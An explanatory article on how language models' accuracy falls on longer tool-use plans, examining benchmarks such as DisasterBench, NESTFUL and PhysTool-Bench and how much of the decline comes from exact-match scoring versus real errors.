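# Exact-match accuracy and plan depth: why language models fail on long tool-use plans

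## Tool-use plans and how they are scored

Language models can fail much more often on tasks that need several calls to outside programs than on tasks that need one. In *DisasterBench*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models in spring 2026. Even the strongest, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was near-perfect on one-call tasks but got only 53 to 61% of four-call tasks right, depending on how they prompted it.

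Chen and colleagues counted a plan as "right" only if every detail of every step matched an answer they had stored in advance. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing what a plan contains and what the scoring program compares.

### What a plan contains

A language model on its own produces only text. To fetch a weather report, do exact arithmetic or analyse a satellite image, it relies on other software, which developers offer to it as a list of tools. Each tool is a function with a name, a short description and a list of the inputs it takes. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the usual arrangement. The developer defines each function in a structured format called a JSON schema. When a user asks something, the model can reply by requesting a function. The developer's application, not the model, runs the function and sends back the output. The model then uses that output to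 write its answer, which in the guide's example is that it is 25C in Paris today.

A tool call is one use of such a function. Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026), in *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling*, write it as a function paired with its arguments. An argument is a named input, such as a city or a file. Each argument needs a value, which usually comes from the user's request or the output of an earlier call. Assigning a value to an argument is called binding, and each assignment is a binding. A plan is the set of calls that a model proposes for a task, with their order and the data that passes between them.

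DisasterBench offers a good example. It is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) built around 26 tools for disaster response, most of them published research models that do things like restore foggy images or estimate damage to buildings. Four of the tools form a chain for floods. One forecasts rainfall, one converts the forecast into another data format, one predicts how deep the water will get, and one works out from the water depths how fast traffic will move. Suppose an emergency manager has a file of recent rainfall measurements and wants to know the traffic speeds to expect. The plan looks like this:

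| Step | Tool | Inputs | Output | Depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `Precipitation_Nowcasting` | `recent_rainfall.nc`, from the user | `PredictedPrecipitation` | no earlier step |
| 1 | `precipitation_data_convert_tool` | `PredictedPrecipitation` from step 0 | `ConvertedPrecipitationData` | step 0 |
| 2 | `Flood_depth_prediction` | `ConvertedPrecipitationData` from step 1 | `PredictedWaterDepths` | step 1 |
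| 3 | `depth_speed_model` | `PredictedWaterDepths` from step 2 | `TrafficSpeed` | step 2 |

The tools, their outputs and the connections between them come from the benchmark. The request and the file name are illustrative, and the table gives each tool one input for simplicity.

There are four bindings here, one per row. Only the binding at step 0 uses something that already exists. When the model writes step 1, there is no rainfall forecast yet, so it has to refer to a result that a later run of the tools would produce. In DisasterBench, the model refers to it with a placeholder that joins the word GENERATED, the number of the earlier step and the name of the output. *NESTFUL* (Basu, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of calls that feed into one another, similarly gives every call a label, such as var_0, which a later argument cites. In both benchmarks, the model has to keep track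 of names for things that do not exist yet.

### The dependency graph

The last column of the table defines the plan's dependency graph, which has a node for each call and an arrow from one call to another whenever the second needs the first one's output. The flood plan's graph is a straight line, 0 → 1 → 2 → 3. A dependency graph can contain no cycles, because a call cannot wait for a result that depends on its own output. Popescu and colleagues use the same kind of graph to separate independent calls, which have no arrows between them and can run at the same time, from dependent ones, which have to wait.

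The calls in the flood plan can run in only one order, but other plans allow more than one. One of the worked examples that Chen and colleagues show to the models starts by generating an image and then restores it to remove the effects of bad weather. One tool then counts the people in the restored image, and another detects objects in it. These two calls both use the restored image, but neither uses the other's output, so they can run in either order.

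Plan length is the number of tool calls in a plan. Dependency depth is the number of arrows on the longest path through its dependency graph. The flood plan and the image plan both have length 4, but the flood plan has depth 3 and the image plan has depth 2. Papers use "depth" for both quantities and for some others. Chen and colleagues use it for the number of steps. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) counts the calls on the longest path instead of the arrows, so its depth is one higher than the dependency depth defined here.

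### Where the reference plan comes from

A reference plan is the plan that a benchmark stores as the correct answer. For DisasterBench, Chen and colleagues first mapped 81 permitted connections, showing which outputs may feed which tools, and took valid reference plans from that map. They then had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, turn each plan into a request like one a disaster manager might write, and told it not to name any tools or reveal the number of steps. Reviewers with backgrounds in remote sensing and disaster management checked every request-plan pair in two rounds and revised or discarded the ambiguous ones.

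The model under test gets the request and a description of all 26 tools, including their inputs and outputs, but not the map of connections. In the flood task, it therefore has to infer from the tool descriptions that a conversion belongs between the rainfall forecast and the flood prediction. The prompt for the simplest planning method also instructs it to use the minimum set of tools and to let each step depend on at most one earlier step.

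### Planning in advance and planning step by step

A model can write out all four flood calls before anything runs. It can also ask for the rainfall forecast, look at what comes back, and only then decide on the next call. Otani and colleagues put the difference in two formulas. Let q be the user's question, a₁, a₂ and so on the calls, and o₁, o₂ and so on the results that the tools return. Write π for the model's way of choosing, and read "~" as "chosen by". Planning in advance is then

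P ~ π(q)

where P is the complete plan (a₁, …, a_T). Planning step by step is

a_t ~ π(q, a₁, o₁, …, a_{t−1}, o_{t−1})

The advance planner has only the question to work from. The step-by-step planner also has a record of everything that has happened so far, which helps if the tools are unpredictable but requires querying the model at every step. Otani and colleagues study a mixed planner, which writes the whole plan in advance, starts running it, and queries the model again only when a call fails. At that point it has the same information as a step-by-step planner with the same history.

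The model might skip the conversion and pass the raw rainfall forecast to the flood tool. If it is working step by step, the flood tool may well return an error, and the model can call the converter and try again. If it wrote the whole plan before running any tools, it gets no error and the mistake stays in the plan. *GRAFT* (2026), a paper on planning with graphs of tools, therefore requires the advance planner to produce a complete sequence that respects every dependency.

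DisasterBench tests only planning in advance. No tool runs at any stage, even with ReAct, a prompting method that usually alternates the model's reasoning with real tool results. Instead, the model writes the "observations" itself, stating what a step produces and what the next one will need. A good score therefore shows that a model can plan without feedback, but not how well it would do if it could see its mistakes.

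### Exact match

Chen and colleagues score plans by exact match. Let Q be the model's plan, with m steps, and R the reference plan, with n steps. Write qᵢ and rᵢ for step i of each. Then:

EM(Q, R) = 1 if m = n and qᵢ = rᵢ for every step i; otherwise EM(Q, R) = 0.

Two steps are equal only if they agree in all six checked fields: the step number, the tool, the inputs, the outputs, the earlier step it depends on, and the outputs it takes from that step. The scoring program ignores a few differences in notation, such as the order of entries in a list of dependencies, but little else. A reply that it cannot parse as a plan scores 0. A model's accuracy is the share of tasks on which it scores 1.

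A model could pick the right four tools for the flood plan in the right order but, at step 2, give the flood tool `PredictedPrecipitation` from step 0 instead of `ConvertedPrecipitationData` from step 1. Steps 0, 1 and 3 would still match the correct plan, but the inputs to step 2 wouldn't, so exact match would fall from 1 to 0. (The model would probably also write "step 0" in the dependency field, but that wouldn't lower the score further.) Chen and colleagues also report tool accuracy, a looser measure that compares only the number of steps, their numbering and the tool names. The plan with the wrong input would still score 1 on tool accuracy.

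In this case the 0 seems fair. The converter works, but no later step uses its result, and the flood tool gets data in the wrong form. If the plan gets as far as returning traffic speeds, they are worthless. Chen and colleagues defend exact match because one wrong binding can send the wrong data into every step that depends on it.

But a plan that got all four tools wrong would also score 0, and so would a plan that differed harmlessly from the reference. *DiG-Plan* (2026), another paper on planning with graphs of tools, lists this problem among the difficulties of its own test, because a request may have several valid plans but the evaluation compares the model's plan with only one.

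### Outcome checks

An outcome check tests the final answer or final state, whatever steps led to it. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a model may finish by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. For the flood plan, an outcome check would run the four tools and check the resulting traffic speeds.

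NESTFUL scores the same plans by their calls and by their final answers, and the two scores can disagree. In one problem, the model must find the radius of a circle that covers half of a square poster 3.4 feet on a side. The reference plan has four calls: it computes the area of the square, divides by 2, divides by pi and takes the square root, which gives 1.3564 feet. A model that divided by pi before dividing by 2 would get the same answer. Its plan would still fail Basu and colleagues' full-sequence score, which requires every call to match the reference, arguments included, because the two middle calls would differ. The plan would count as a success under their "win rate", which requires that all the calls run and that the final answer equals the stored one.

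Anthropic favors scoring outcomes. Its engineers report that checking for a particular sequence of tool calls makes tests too brittle, because models regularly find valid approaches that the test designers did not anticipate. They also recommend writing a working reference solution for each task. Unlike the reference plan in DisasterBench, this solution is used to show that the task can be solved and that the scoring program works, and other answers can also pass.

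This is a good argument where the tools can run and the correct result is known. NESTFUL has working code for every function and a stored answer for every problem, so running a plan is easy. Doing the same for DisasterBench would require getting 26 research tools to work together and running them on every plan from every model, with suitable data for each task. Comparing two pieces of text takes much less work. It also catches wrong plans that happen to produce the right answer, which an outcome check can miss. A model that multiplies 2 by 2 when the task calls for adding them still gets 4, so an outcome check on that one task would pass it.

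## How accuracy falls as plans get longer

DisasterBench shows the decline fairly clearly because every task has a reference plan of known length. Of its 233 tasks, 35 need a single call, 166 need a chain of calls, and 32 need a branching plan. The reference plans range from one to nine calls and average 2.53. Each of the 14 models attempted every task with each of five planning methods, producing 16,310 plans. Slightly under half of them matched the reference exactly.

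### From one call to four

Chen and colleagues report that accuracy dropped sharply beyond two steps for all 14 models, whatever the method. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, the best model in the test, lost about 40 points between one call and four. It got 73% of all tasks right under its best method, while Ministral-3B, a small model from Mistral, got 37% under its best.

The five methods differ in how much work goes into a plan before the model settles on it. In direct prompting, the model writes the plan immediately. In chain-of-thought prompting, it first reasons in prose. With ReAct, it reasons through the plan one step at a time. Tree-of-thought generates several candidate plans, then asks the model to vote for the best. Reasoning via Planning (RAP) splits the task into sub-questions, explores many ways of answering them and scores each one. RAP takes roughly 50 to 200 requests to the model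 per task, compared with one for direct prompting. Despite the extra requests, RAP got an average of 41% of tasks right across all models, compared with 45% for direct prompting and 54% for ReAct.

Some of ReAct's lead may come from its prompt, which contains four worked examples, compared with two for chain-of-thought and none for direct prompting. One of ReAct's examples shows three of the flood plan's four calls in order: the rainfall forecast, the conversion and the flood prediction.

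The accuracy gaps between methods narrow as plans get longer. Chen and colleagues suggest that errors accumulate until the choice of method hardly matters. That may be right, but gaps in percentage points tend to shrink anyway when accuracy falls. Suppose one method gets 80% of short plans right and another gets 60%, and both lose half their successes on longer plans. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 10, but the first method still gets a third more plans right than the second.

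The search settings may have hurt tree-of-thought's accuracy on long plans. Chen and colleagues fixed its search at two rounds of expansion, because that was close to the average plan length, and kept only one candidate after each round. A four-call plan may need a deeper search. But these settings can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy also fell sharply under direct prompting, which involves no search.

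Chen and colleagues ran each method only once. Tree-of-thought and RAP rely on random variation in the model's output, so their scores could differ on a second run. That variation is probably much too small to explain a fall of about 40 points. It's less clear how many tasks each point on the curve represents. The paper reports 35 tasks with one call, 167 with two to four, and three with five or more, which adds up to 205 tasks, not 233. By that count, the benchmark provides almost no evidence about plans longer than four calls.

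### Where plans first go wrong

A single early mistake can spoil everything after it, so counting all the errors in a failed plan would be misleading. Chen and colleagues instead look for the first failure, the earliest step at which the plan departs from the reference. Their program works as follows:

1. If the model returned no plan, or one that the program cannot read, the failure is structural.
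2. Otherwise, the program pairs the first step of the model's plan with the first step of the reference plan, the second with the second, and so on until the shorter plan runs out. For each pair it compares the step number, then the tool, then the inputs and outputs, then the dependencies. It stops at the first difference. A different tool counts as a tool mismatch, and any other difference counts as a parameter binding error.
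3. If all the pairs match but one plan is longer, the failure is structural. The model either stopped early or added steps at the end.

Across all models and methods, the first error in the 8,523 failures was a wrong tool in 48.8% of cases, a wrong parameter binding in 35.8% and a structural error in 15.4%. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is telling apart tools that sound alike but do different jobs. DisasterBench has many such tools, such as one that detects objects in fog and another that detects them in low light.

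The order of the checks weakens this conclusion. Suppose a model leaves the converter out of the flood plan and goes straight from the rainfall forecast to the flood tool. Step 0 matches, but at step 1 the program compares the flood tool with the expected converter and records a wrong tool, even though the model skipped a step rather than confusing two similar tools. The flood tool's input is also wrong, but the program doesn't record this because it checks the tool first. A needless step in the middle of a plan usually gets recorded as a wrong tool too. Only steps missing or added at the end count as structural errors, so the 15.4% understates how often models get the number of steps wrong.

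The ordering also helps explain why dependency errors are almost never the first error found (at most about 2% of failures under any method). A reference to an earlier result is part of a step's input, so if a model refers to the wrong step, the program will usually find the wrong input before it checks the dependencies.

| Method | Average exact match | First error: wrong tool | First error: wrong binding | First error: structural |
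|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 44.9% | 50.4% | 34.6% | 15.0% |
| Chain-of-thought | 51.4% | 54.6% | 31.7% | 13.7% |
| Tree-of-thought | 46.9% | 52.3% | 31.0% | 16.7% |
| RAP | 41.2% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 17.7% |
| ReAct | 54.3% | 58.2% | 28.7% | 13.1% |

RAP fails differently from the other methods. Half of its first errors are wrong bindings, and it stopped early in 11% of its failures, compared with 1 to 2% for the others. Chen and colleagues suspect that weaker models judge unfinished plans poorly, so the search ends before the plan is complete.

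These averages give more weight to weak models, because weak models fail more. Gemini failed 62 of the 233 tasks with tree-of-thought. Its first error was a wrong tool in 34 of them, a wrong binding in 26 and an extra step at the end in two. Ministral-14B failed 155 tasks with chain-of-thought, and in 59 of them its first error was continuing after the plan was complete.

Some binding errors may have more to do with the output format than with tracking data between steps. When DeepSeek-V3.2 reasoned in prose before writing its plan, its accuracy fell from 58% to 36%, and wrong bindings rose from about a third of its first failures to about three-quarters. When Chen and colleagues repeated the test with a setting that forces the model's output into valid JSON, accuracy rose to 62%. The model could evidently work out most of the bindings but had trouble writing them in the required format after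 reasoning in prose.

### Right tools, wrong plan

Tool accuracy, which ignores the bindings, was higher than exact match for every model under every method, by an average of 6.7 points with chain-of-thought and 9.0 with tree-of-thought. The gap was largest with direct prompting of Llama-3.3-70B, which chose all the right tools on 61% of tasks but produced a fully correct plan on only 39%.

Chen and colleagues find no clear link between the size of this gap and model strength. The gap averages 9.3 points for Gemini and 9.7 for Ministral-3B. But Gemini gets all the tools right far more often, so many more of its plans can lose points on bindings. Among plans with all the right tools, about one in nine of Gemini's contain another error, compared with about one in three of Ministral-3B's, so the stronger model is much better at bindings on this measure.

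Even so, bindings account for a minority of Gemini's failures. With tree-of-thought, 41 of its 62 failed plans had a wrong tool or the wrong number of steps. The other 21 used the right tools throughout but failed for another reason.

Chen and colleagues also tested simple programs that use no language model. One received all the correct tools in the correct order and filled in the parameters at random. It scored 0% on exact match. They take this as evidence that binding is a separate obstacle even when the choice of tools is perfect. The result does show that exact match requires more than the right tools, but it gives little indication of how hard it is to fill in the parameters, because random ones would almost never be right. A better comparison would be a program that connects each tool to the most recent output of a suitable type, which might do quite well on a benchmark made up mostly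 of straight chains.

None of these figures shows how many of the plans would have worked, since no tool ever ran.

### The same fall without bindings

*Beyond APIs* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports an even steeper decline in a test that involves no binding. Its benchmark, PhysTool-Bench, covers physical tools such as handsaws and vacuum cleaners. A model is given a picture of a place like a workshop or a kitchen and an instruction such as preparing a wooden shelf, and must list the tools needed in order of use. The benchmark has 2,510 tasks. On average, a picture contains 8.6 tools, and the task requires 3.1 of them.

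The scoring rule is strict about the choice of tools but more tolerant about their order. Each required tool tⱼ has a step number sⱼ. An answer scores 1 if it meets two conditions:

- it lists every required tool exactly once and nothing else;
- whenever sⱼ < sₖ, tool tⱼ comes before tool tₖ.

Tools with the same step number can come in any order. If a job calls for gloves and goggles at step 1 and a saw at step 2, the gloves and goggles can swap places, but the saw has to come last. Harmless differences in order therefore don't lower the score, at least where the step numbers are right.

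Exact match fell from 34.5% on tasks with two tools to 0.5% on tasks with six or more. A constant success rate per tool would have given about 4% at six tools. Longer tasks were no harder to start, since the model got the first tool right 54 to 57% of the time at every length. But on tasks that needed at least four tools, it got the first three right less than 20% of the time.

These numbers are much more likely to describe Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model named in the text, than Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the open Alibaba model named in the chart's caption. Over the whole benchmark, Gemini got the first tool right 55.8% of the time, which fits the range in the chart, compared with 40.5% for Qwen. Gemini was also the best of the 13 models overall, with 21% of tasks fully correct, or 32% if unnecessary tools are ignored.

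For every model whose errors Ma, Zhou and colleagues broke down by type, the most common failure was replacing a required tool with something else. They examined 100 of Gemini's failures and found that only 22% of the tools it missed were hidden or too small to make out. In 41% of cases, Gemini had named the tool when asked to list everything in the picture, but left it out of the plan.

The results for the longest plans call for caution. Every task started with one to three required tools. Gemini 3.1 Pro then reviewed the answers and could move tools between the required set and the distractors, which are the unneeded objects in the picture. Any task with four or more required tools must have gained some of them in that review. A reasonable person could probably do some of those tasks with fewer tools, and would score 0 for doing so.

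One member of the research team attempted 100 tasks and got 38% exactly right, rising to 75% on those they rated as highly familiar. Because this person beat every model, Ma, Zhou and colleagues argue that models fall short because of limited ability and not because the tasks are ambiguous. But the person still missed 25% of the highly familiar tasks, which may reflect disagreement about the correct answer. One person's average over tasks of all lengths also cannot show whether people become less accurate as the number of tools rises.

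### When the model decides how many calls to make

DisasterBench and PhysTool-Bench group tasks by the length of the reference answer. Some other tests group them by the number of calls the model actually made, which can produce very different results.

In *TOOLMATH*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) turned the worked solutions to a standard set of mathematics problems into about 12,000 small tools. The model makes a brief plan, then calls tools one at a time and sees each result. Accuracy depends only on the final answer. The older or smaller models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3-8B and Qwen 2.5-7B, were much less accurate in runs with more calls, while the accuracy of GPT-5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed fairly steady.

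GPT-5's line is flat mostly because it avoided the tools. Given only the right tools, it used them on 3.9% of questions but got 99.2% of all questions right. In the test behind the curve, which added five tools from other problems, it used tools on 5.1% of questions. Choi and colleagues warn that GPT-5 tends to solve a problem directly when it would otherwise need a long series of calls, so its curve doesn't show that it could carry out such a series. Claude's results are more informative because it used tools on about two-thirds of questions, and it got 97 to 98% of those right.

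Choi and colleagues also grouped questions by the number of solution steps that have to wait for one another. This grouping doesn't depend on what the model chose to do. For GPT-4o-mini, accuracy was:

| Dependent steps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 80% | 88% | 83% | 86% | 68% | 45% | 40% | 14% |
| Only the right tools | 100% | 88% | 82% | 83% | 72% | 60% | 33% | 43% |

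Accuracy in the first row falls from 88% at two steps to 45% at six, even though that row involves no tool calls. Much of the decline in the second row must therefore come from the mathematics getting harder. The accuracy levels are also hard to reconcile with the 57.9% that Choi and colleagues report for GPT-4o-mini over all questions with the right tools, and the last column seems to be based on about seven questions, so the overall trend is more reliable than the individual numbers.

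How fast accuracy falls with plan length can depend on the planning method. An older benchmark, *m&m's* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2024), tested models on 882 tasks that needed one, two or three tools for working with text, images and sound. A plan counted as correct if its tool names matched the reference. GPT-4 got 79%, 81% and 67% of plans right at the three lengths when it wrote the whole plan in advance, and 84%, 70% and 57% when it planned step by step. The difference between the methods was much greater for GPT-3.5, which fell from 74% with one tool to 55% with three when planning in advance, but from 67% to 12% when planning step by step.

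Ma, Huang and colleagues found that models planning step by step often stopped after a message that a step had succeeded, whether or not they had finished the user's task. Stopping after the first success does no harm on a one-tool task but guarantees failure on a three-tool task. GPT-3.5's steep decline was therefore partly due to stopping too early, which is a different problem from choosing the wrong tool or losing track of data.

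### Newer models

Newer models have replaced most of the ones behind these curves. For example, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 in April 2026, and OpenAI has since released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. Good depth curves for late-2026 models are hard to find, but a few results come close.

*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 52 chains of two to 20 calls. With ordinary tool calls, two versions of GPT-5.6 got 98% and 96% of the chains right, and a third got 83%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each got 81%. At face value, these scores are far better than any in DisasterBench, and on much longer chains.

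However, the test is much easier in some ways. Its tools only return the arguments they receive. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, matched the best score of 98%, and the even older GPT-4o beat Claude Sonnet 5 by 11 points. The differences may therefore depend more on how each model writes its calls than on how well it plans. With only 52 chains, these models' scores also have margins of error of about 5 to 11 points.

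Length still seems to have mattered. Patel and colleagues also had the models write a short program that makes all the calls at once. This worked no better than ordinary calls on short chains, but was 18.8 points more accurate on chains of 12 or more. They attribute the difference to the extra exchange with the model that ordinary calling needs for every link.

*MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu et al., 2026) tested even newer models on tasks in a simulated phone with 212 tools. GPT-6 Astra scored 75.8% on the tool-use part of the benchmark, and Claude Opus 5 scored 77.6%. Both could see the results of their calls and respond to errors. On this test, they were barely ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model in DisasterBench, which scored 75.4%. All seven models examined in detail scored below 80% on tasks that test dependencies between steps. These figures are averages over tasks of different lengths,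 so they don't show how accuracy changes with plan length.

Two other benchmarks from June 2026 break their results down by length, and both find that accuracy declines on longer tasks. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) groups tasks by the length of the shortest valid solution, so the grouping doesn't depend on one stored plan. Accuracy generally falls as that length increases, and falls more sharply when some of the tools are blocked. *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), which tests models with unreliable tools, reports lower accuracy on tasks that need more of them. The decline isn't perfectly steady for every model, which the paper attributes to other sources of difficulty, such as the type of fault and the dependencies between calls.

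## How much of the fall comes from exact-match scoring

Most of these declines appear in tests that count a plan as right only if everything the scorer checks is right. Models may therefore handle each part of a long plan about as well as each part of a short one, and the scoring rule may produce the steep fall. This argument has two premises. The first is that exact match combines many checks into a single pass or fail, so a small error rate per check becomes a large failure rate for the whole plan. The second is that a long plan often has several correct versions, but the benchmark stores only one.

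### Many checks, one score

Suppose each step has five checked fields, and a model gets each field right with probability f, whatever happens in the other fields. A plan with d steps has 5d fields, and all of them have to be right, so the plan matches the reference with probability

f^(5d)

| Fields right | One step (5 fields) | Four steps (20 fields) | Eight steps (40 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
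| 90% | 59% | 12% | 1.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 96% |

In the 99% row, exact-match accuracy falls from 95% on one-step plans to 67% on eight-step plans, even though the model fills in each field equally well in both. The last column shows how steady progress can look abrupt. If three successive models get 90%, 95% and 99% of fields right, their exact-match accuracy on eight-step plans rises from 1.5% to 13% to 67%.

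This argument comes from a dispute about what happens as models get larger. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it, larger ones have it, and extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued in reply that the choice of metric creates most of these jumps. If a model gets each token of an answer (a digit or a fragment of a word, for example) right with probability p, it gets all L tokens right with probability about p^L, and the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p). As p rises smoothly with model size, the number of wrong tokens falls smoothly, but for long answers p^L stays near zero for a while and then rises sharply.

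Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on arithmetic with four models from OpenAI's GPT-3 family. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy rose abruptly with model size. When they scored the same answers by how many edits it would take to correct them, the improvement was gradual. Each extra digit in the answer also cut accuracy by about the same proportion, as in the rows of the table. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, over 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics, exact string match and an all-or-nothing multiple-choice score. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors in different tokens are not independent, and offer p^L only as an approximation.

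Later work found jumps that remain under continuous metrics. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' performance on two multiple-choice exams over the course of training. Both their accuracy and the probability they gave to the correct answer began to improve only after their general error in predicting text had dropped below a threshold. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), which is closer to the case of plans, replaced exact match with a continuous counterpart, the error on the worst token in the answer. Models that had learned addition from different random starting points still fell into separate clusters under this measure. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not all.

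These replies concern models that grow or train, whereas the tool-use curves follow one fixed model over longer and longer plans. If f is constant, combining checks means that each extra step removes the same proportion of the remaining successes, so the largest drop in percentage points comes at the start. A curve that stays level for several steps and then drops sharply needs another explanation.

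The table also overstates the effect if errors come in groups, as they often do. In DisasterBench, a model that takes its data from the wrong earlier step makes three errors at once: in the input, the dependency and the description of what it takes from that step. If all the errors in a step came together like this, 99% accuracy per field would give 96% on four-step plans (0.99⁴), not 82%. Real plans probably fall between these figures.

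DisasterBench's figures put an upper limit on how much the extra fields matter. Scoring the same plans by tool accuracy, which ignores bindings, would turn only 13 to 17% of failed plans into successes, depending on the planning method, and some of those plans would have sent the wrong data to a tool.

A score can also be harsh without being wrong. If a plan needs all 40 of its fields to be correct, a model that gets 99% of fields right will produce a broken plan about a third of the time. The average over fields would be 99%, but an emergency manager still couldn't use one plan in three. Requiring every field to be correct can therefore explain a fall in the score even if the model is just as accurate on each step, but the failures are real. When the scorer rejects a valid alternative, however, the score is wrong because the plan would have worked.

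### Several correct plans, one reference

One of the worked examples in DisasterBench's ReAct prompt has five calls. It generates images (G), looks for anomalies in forests (F) and in urban areas (U), and then has GeoChat, a model that answers questions about images, describe each of the two results (f and u). G has to come first, F before f, and U before u. That leaves six valid orders:

GFfUu, GFUfu, GFUuf, GUFfu, GUFuf, GUuFf

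If the scorer accepted only one of these orders, a model that always wrote a correct plan but picked the order at random would be marked correct one time in six.

When every call depends on at most one earlier call, and n is the number of calls, there is a simple formula for the number of valid orders:

n! / (s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ)

Here sᵢ is one plus the number of calls that depend on call i, directly or indirectly. For the example above, this gives 120 / (5 × 2 × 1 × 2 × 1) = 6 valid orders. A chain has only one valid order, however long it is. At the other extreme, a plan in which one call feeds four independent calls has 24.

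Chen and colleagues defend a fixed order by arguing that later steps use the outputs of particular earlier ones. That is right for a chain, but it gives no reason to put forests before cities. The problem is limited in DisasterBench because only 32 of its 233 tasks, or 13.7%, have branching plans. If a model solved all 32 and chose at random between two valid orders, exact match would lower its overall score by about 7 points. The score would fall by the full 13.7 points only if the model solved every branching task and never picked the stored order. The branching plans are also not especially long, averaging 2.75 calls compared with 2.79 for chains, and at most ten of them can have four calls.

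Even this limited effect could matter for the best models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview failed only 62 tasks with tree-of-thought, so in principle up to half of its failures could be harmless reorderings. The published error counts don't rule this out, because the program usually records a swap as a wrong tool at the first step that moved. Tool accuracy doesn't rule it out either, because it also compares the tools step by step. Rescoring the existing plans with every valid order accepted would show how many failures are harmless reorderings, without new model runs.

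In about 12% of DisasterBench's failures, the model wrote the whole reference plan correctly but then added unnecessary steps. Many of these plans might pass an outcome check, although they violate the instruction to use as few tools as possible. Mostly weaker models made this error, and Gemini rarely did.

Sometimes one tool can replace another. For example, a model could find out what a picture shows with image captioning or object detection instead of image classification. Ma, Huang and colleagues measured how much such substitutions matter in m&m's. For each tool, they looked for others with the same input and output types, asked GPT-4 for tools that do the same job, and checked the candidates by hand. They accepted plans with any combination of valid substitutes.

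Accepting unlisted substitutes recovered 1 to 5% of examples. GPT-4 gained 1.8 points when it planned in advance, or about 16 of the 882 tasks. Even if all 16 were three-tool tasks, its accuracy on those would rise only from 67% to 70%, well below the 81% it got with two tools. Unlisted substitutes therefore explain little of the fall from two tools to three. The result is weaker evidence about long plans with branches, because every plan in m&m's is a short sequence.

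Differences in wording lower the score much more. GPT-4 got 71% of m&m's plans right when the scorer compared only the names of tools and arguments, but about 15% when the argument values also had to match exactly. Accepting any text that implied the reference text raised the score to 41–43%. Some of the tools take free text, such as a prompt for an image generator, which can be written well in many ways. DisasterBench mostly avoids this problem because its inputs are largely file names and references to earlier outputs. Rewarding a model only for matching a single reference can harm training for the same reason.

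Accuracy still falls under scorers that ignore irrelevant differences in order, which suggests that fixed orders are not the main cause of the fall. PhysTool-Bench has such a scorer, and accuracy there fell to 0.5%. *TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested models on tasks with three to more than ten tools, storing independent calls as unordered sets and comparing only tool names. Accuracy declined for every model as the number of tools grew, most steeply between three and five.

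He and colleagues also had a language model compare the final answers with stored ones, which amounts to a rough outcome check. Averaged over the ten models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, the results were:

| Type of task | Exact match on tool names | Correct final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of dependent calls | 73% | 74% |
| Independent calls, vaguely worded request | 31% | 41% |

On chains, the two scores are nearly the same. On independent calls with vague requests, exact match is 10 points lower, probably in part because more than one set of tools can be reasonable for a vague request. The scores may agree on chains partly by luck. A plan can name all the right tools and still fail because of a bad argument, and such plans would offset some of those that reach the right answer without an exact match.

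Models also fail when there is no reference plan to match. *RecToolBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies systems that use tools to recommend products and places. Its most complex tasks have no stored reference plan because several combinations of parallel and sequential calls may be valid. Models did well on checks of whether their calls were valid and ran, but they found the item the user wanted much less often. In FuncBenchGen, which checks only the final value, accuracy also falls as the required series of calls gets longer.

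### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument over whether a fall like this is real concerns puzzles rather than tool use. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long trains of thought before answering, on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, or 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.

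The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked that each move was legal and that the puzzle ended in the right position. Any legal solution counted, even one with more moves than necessary, so the fall in accuracy can't be explained by the scoring rejecting valid alternatives. But a single illegal move meant failure. On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the models began to write shorter reasoning, despite a generous limit of 64,000 tokens.

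Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, objected that these results mostly reflected the design of the experiment. Long move lists might not fit within the output limit, and one model had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The Apple team had also scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, which have no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, although he ran too few trials for a precise success rate.

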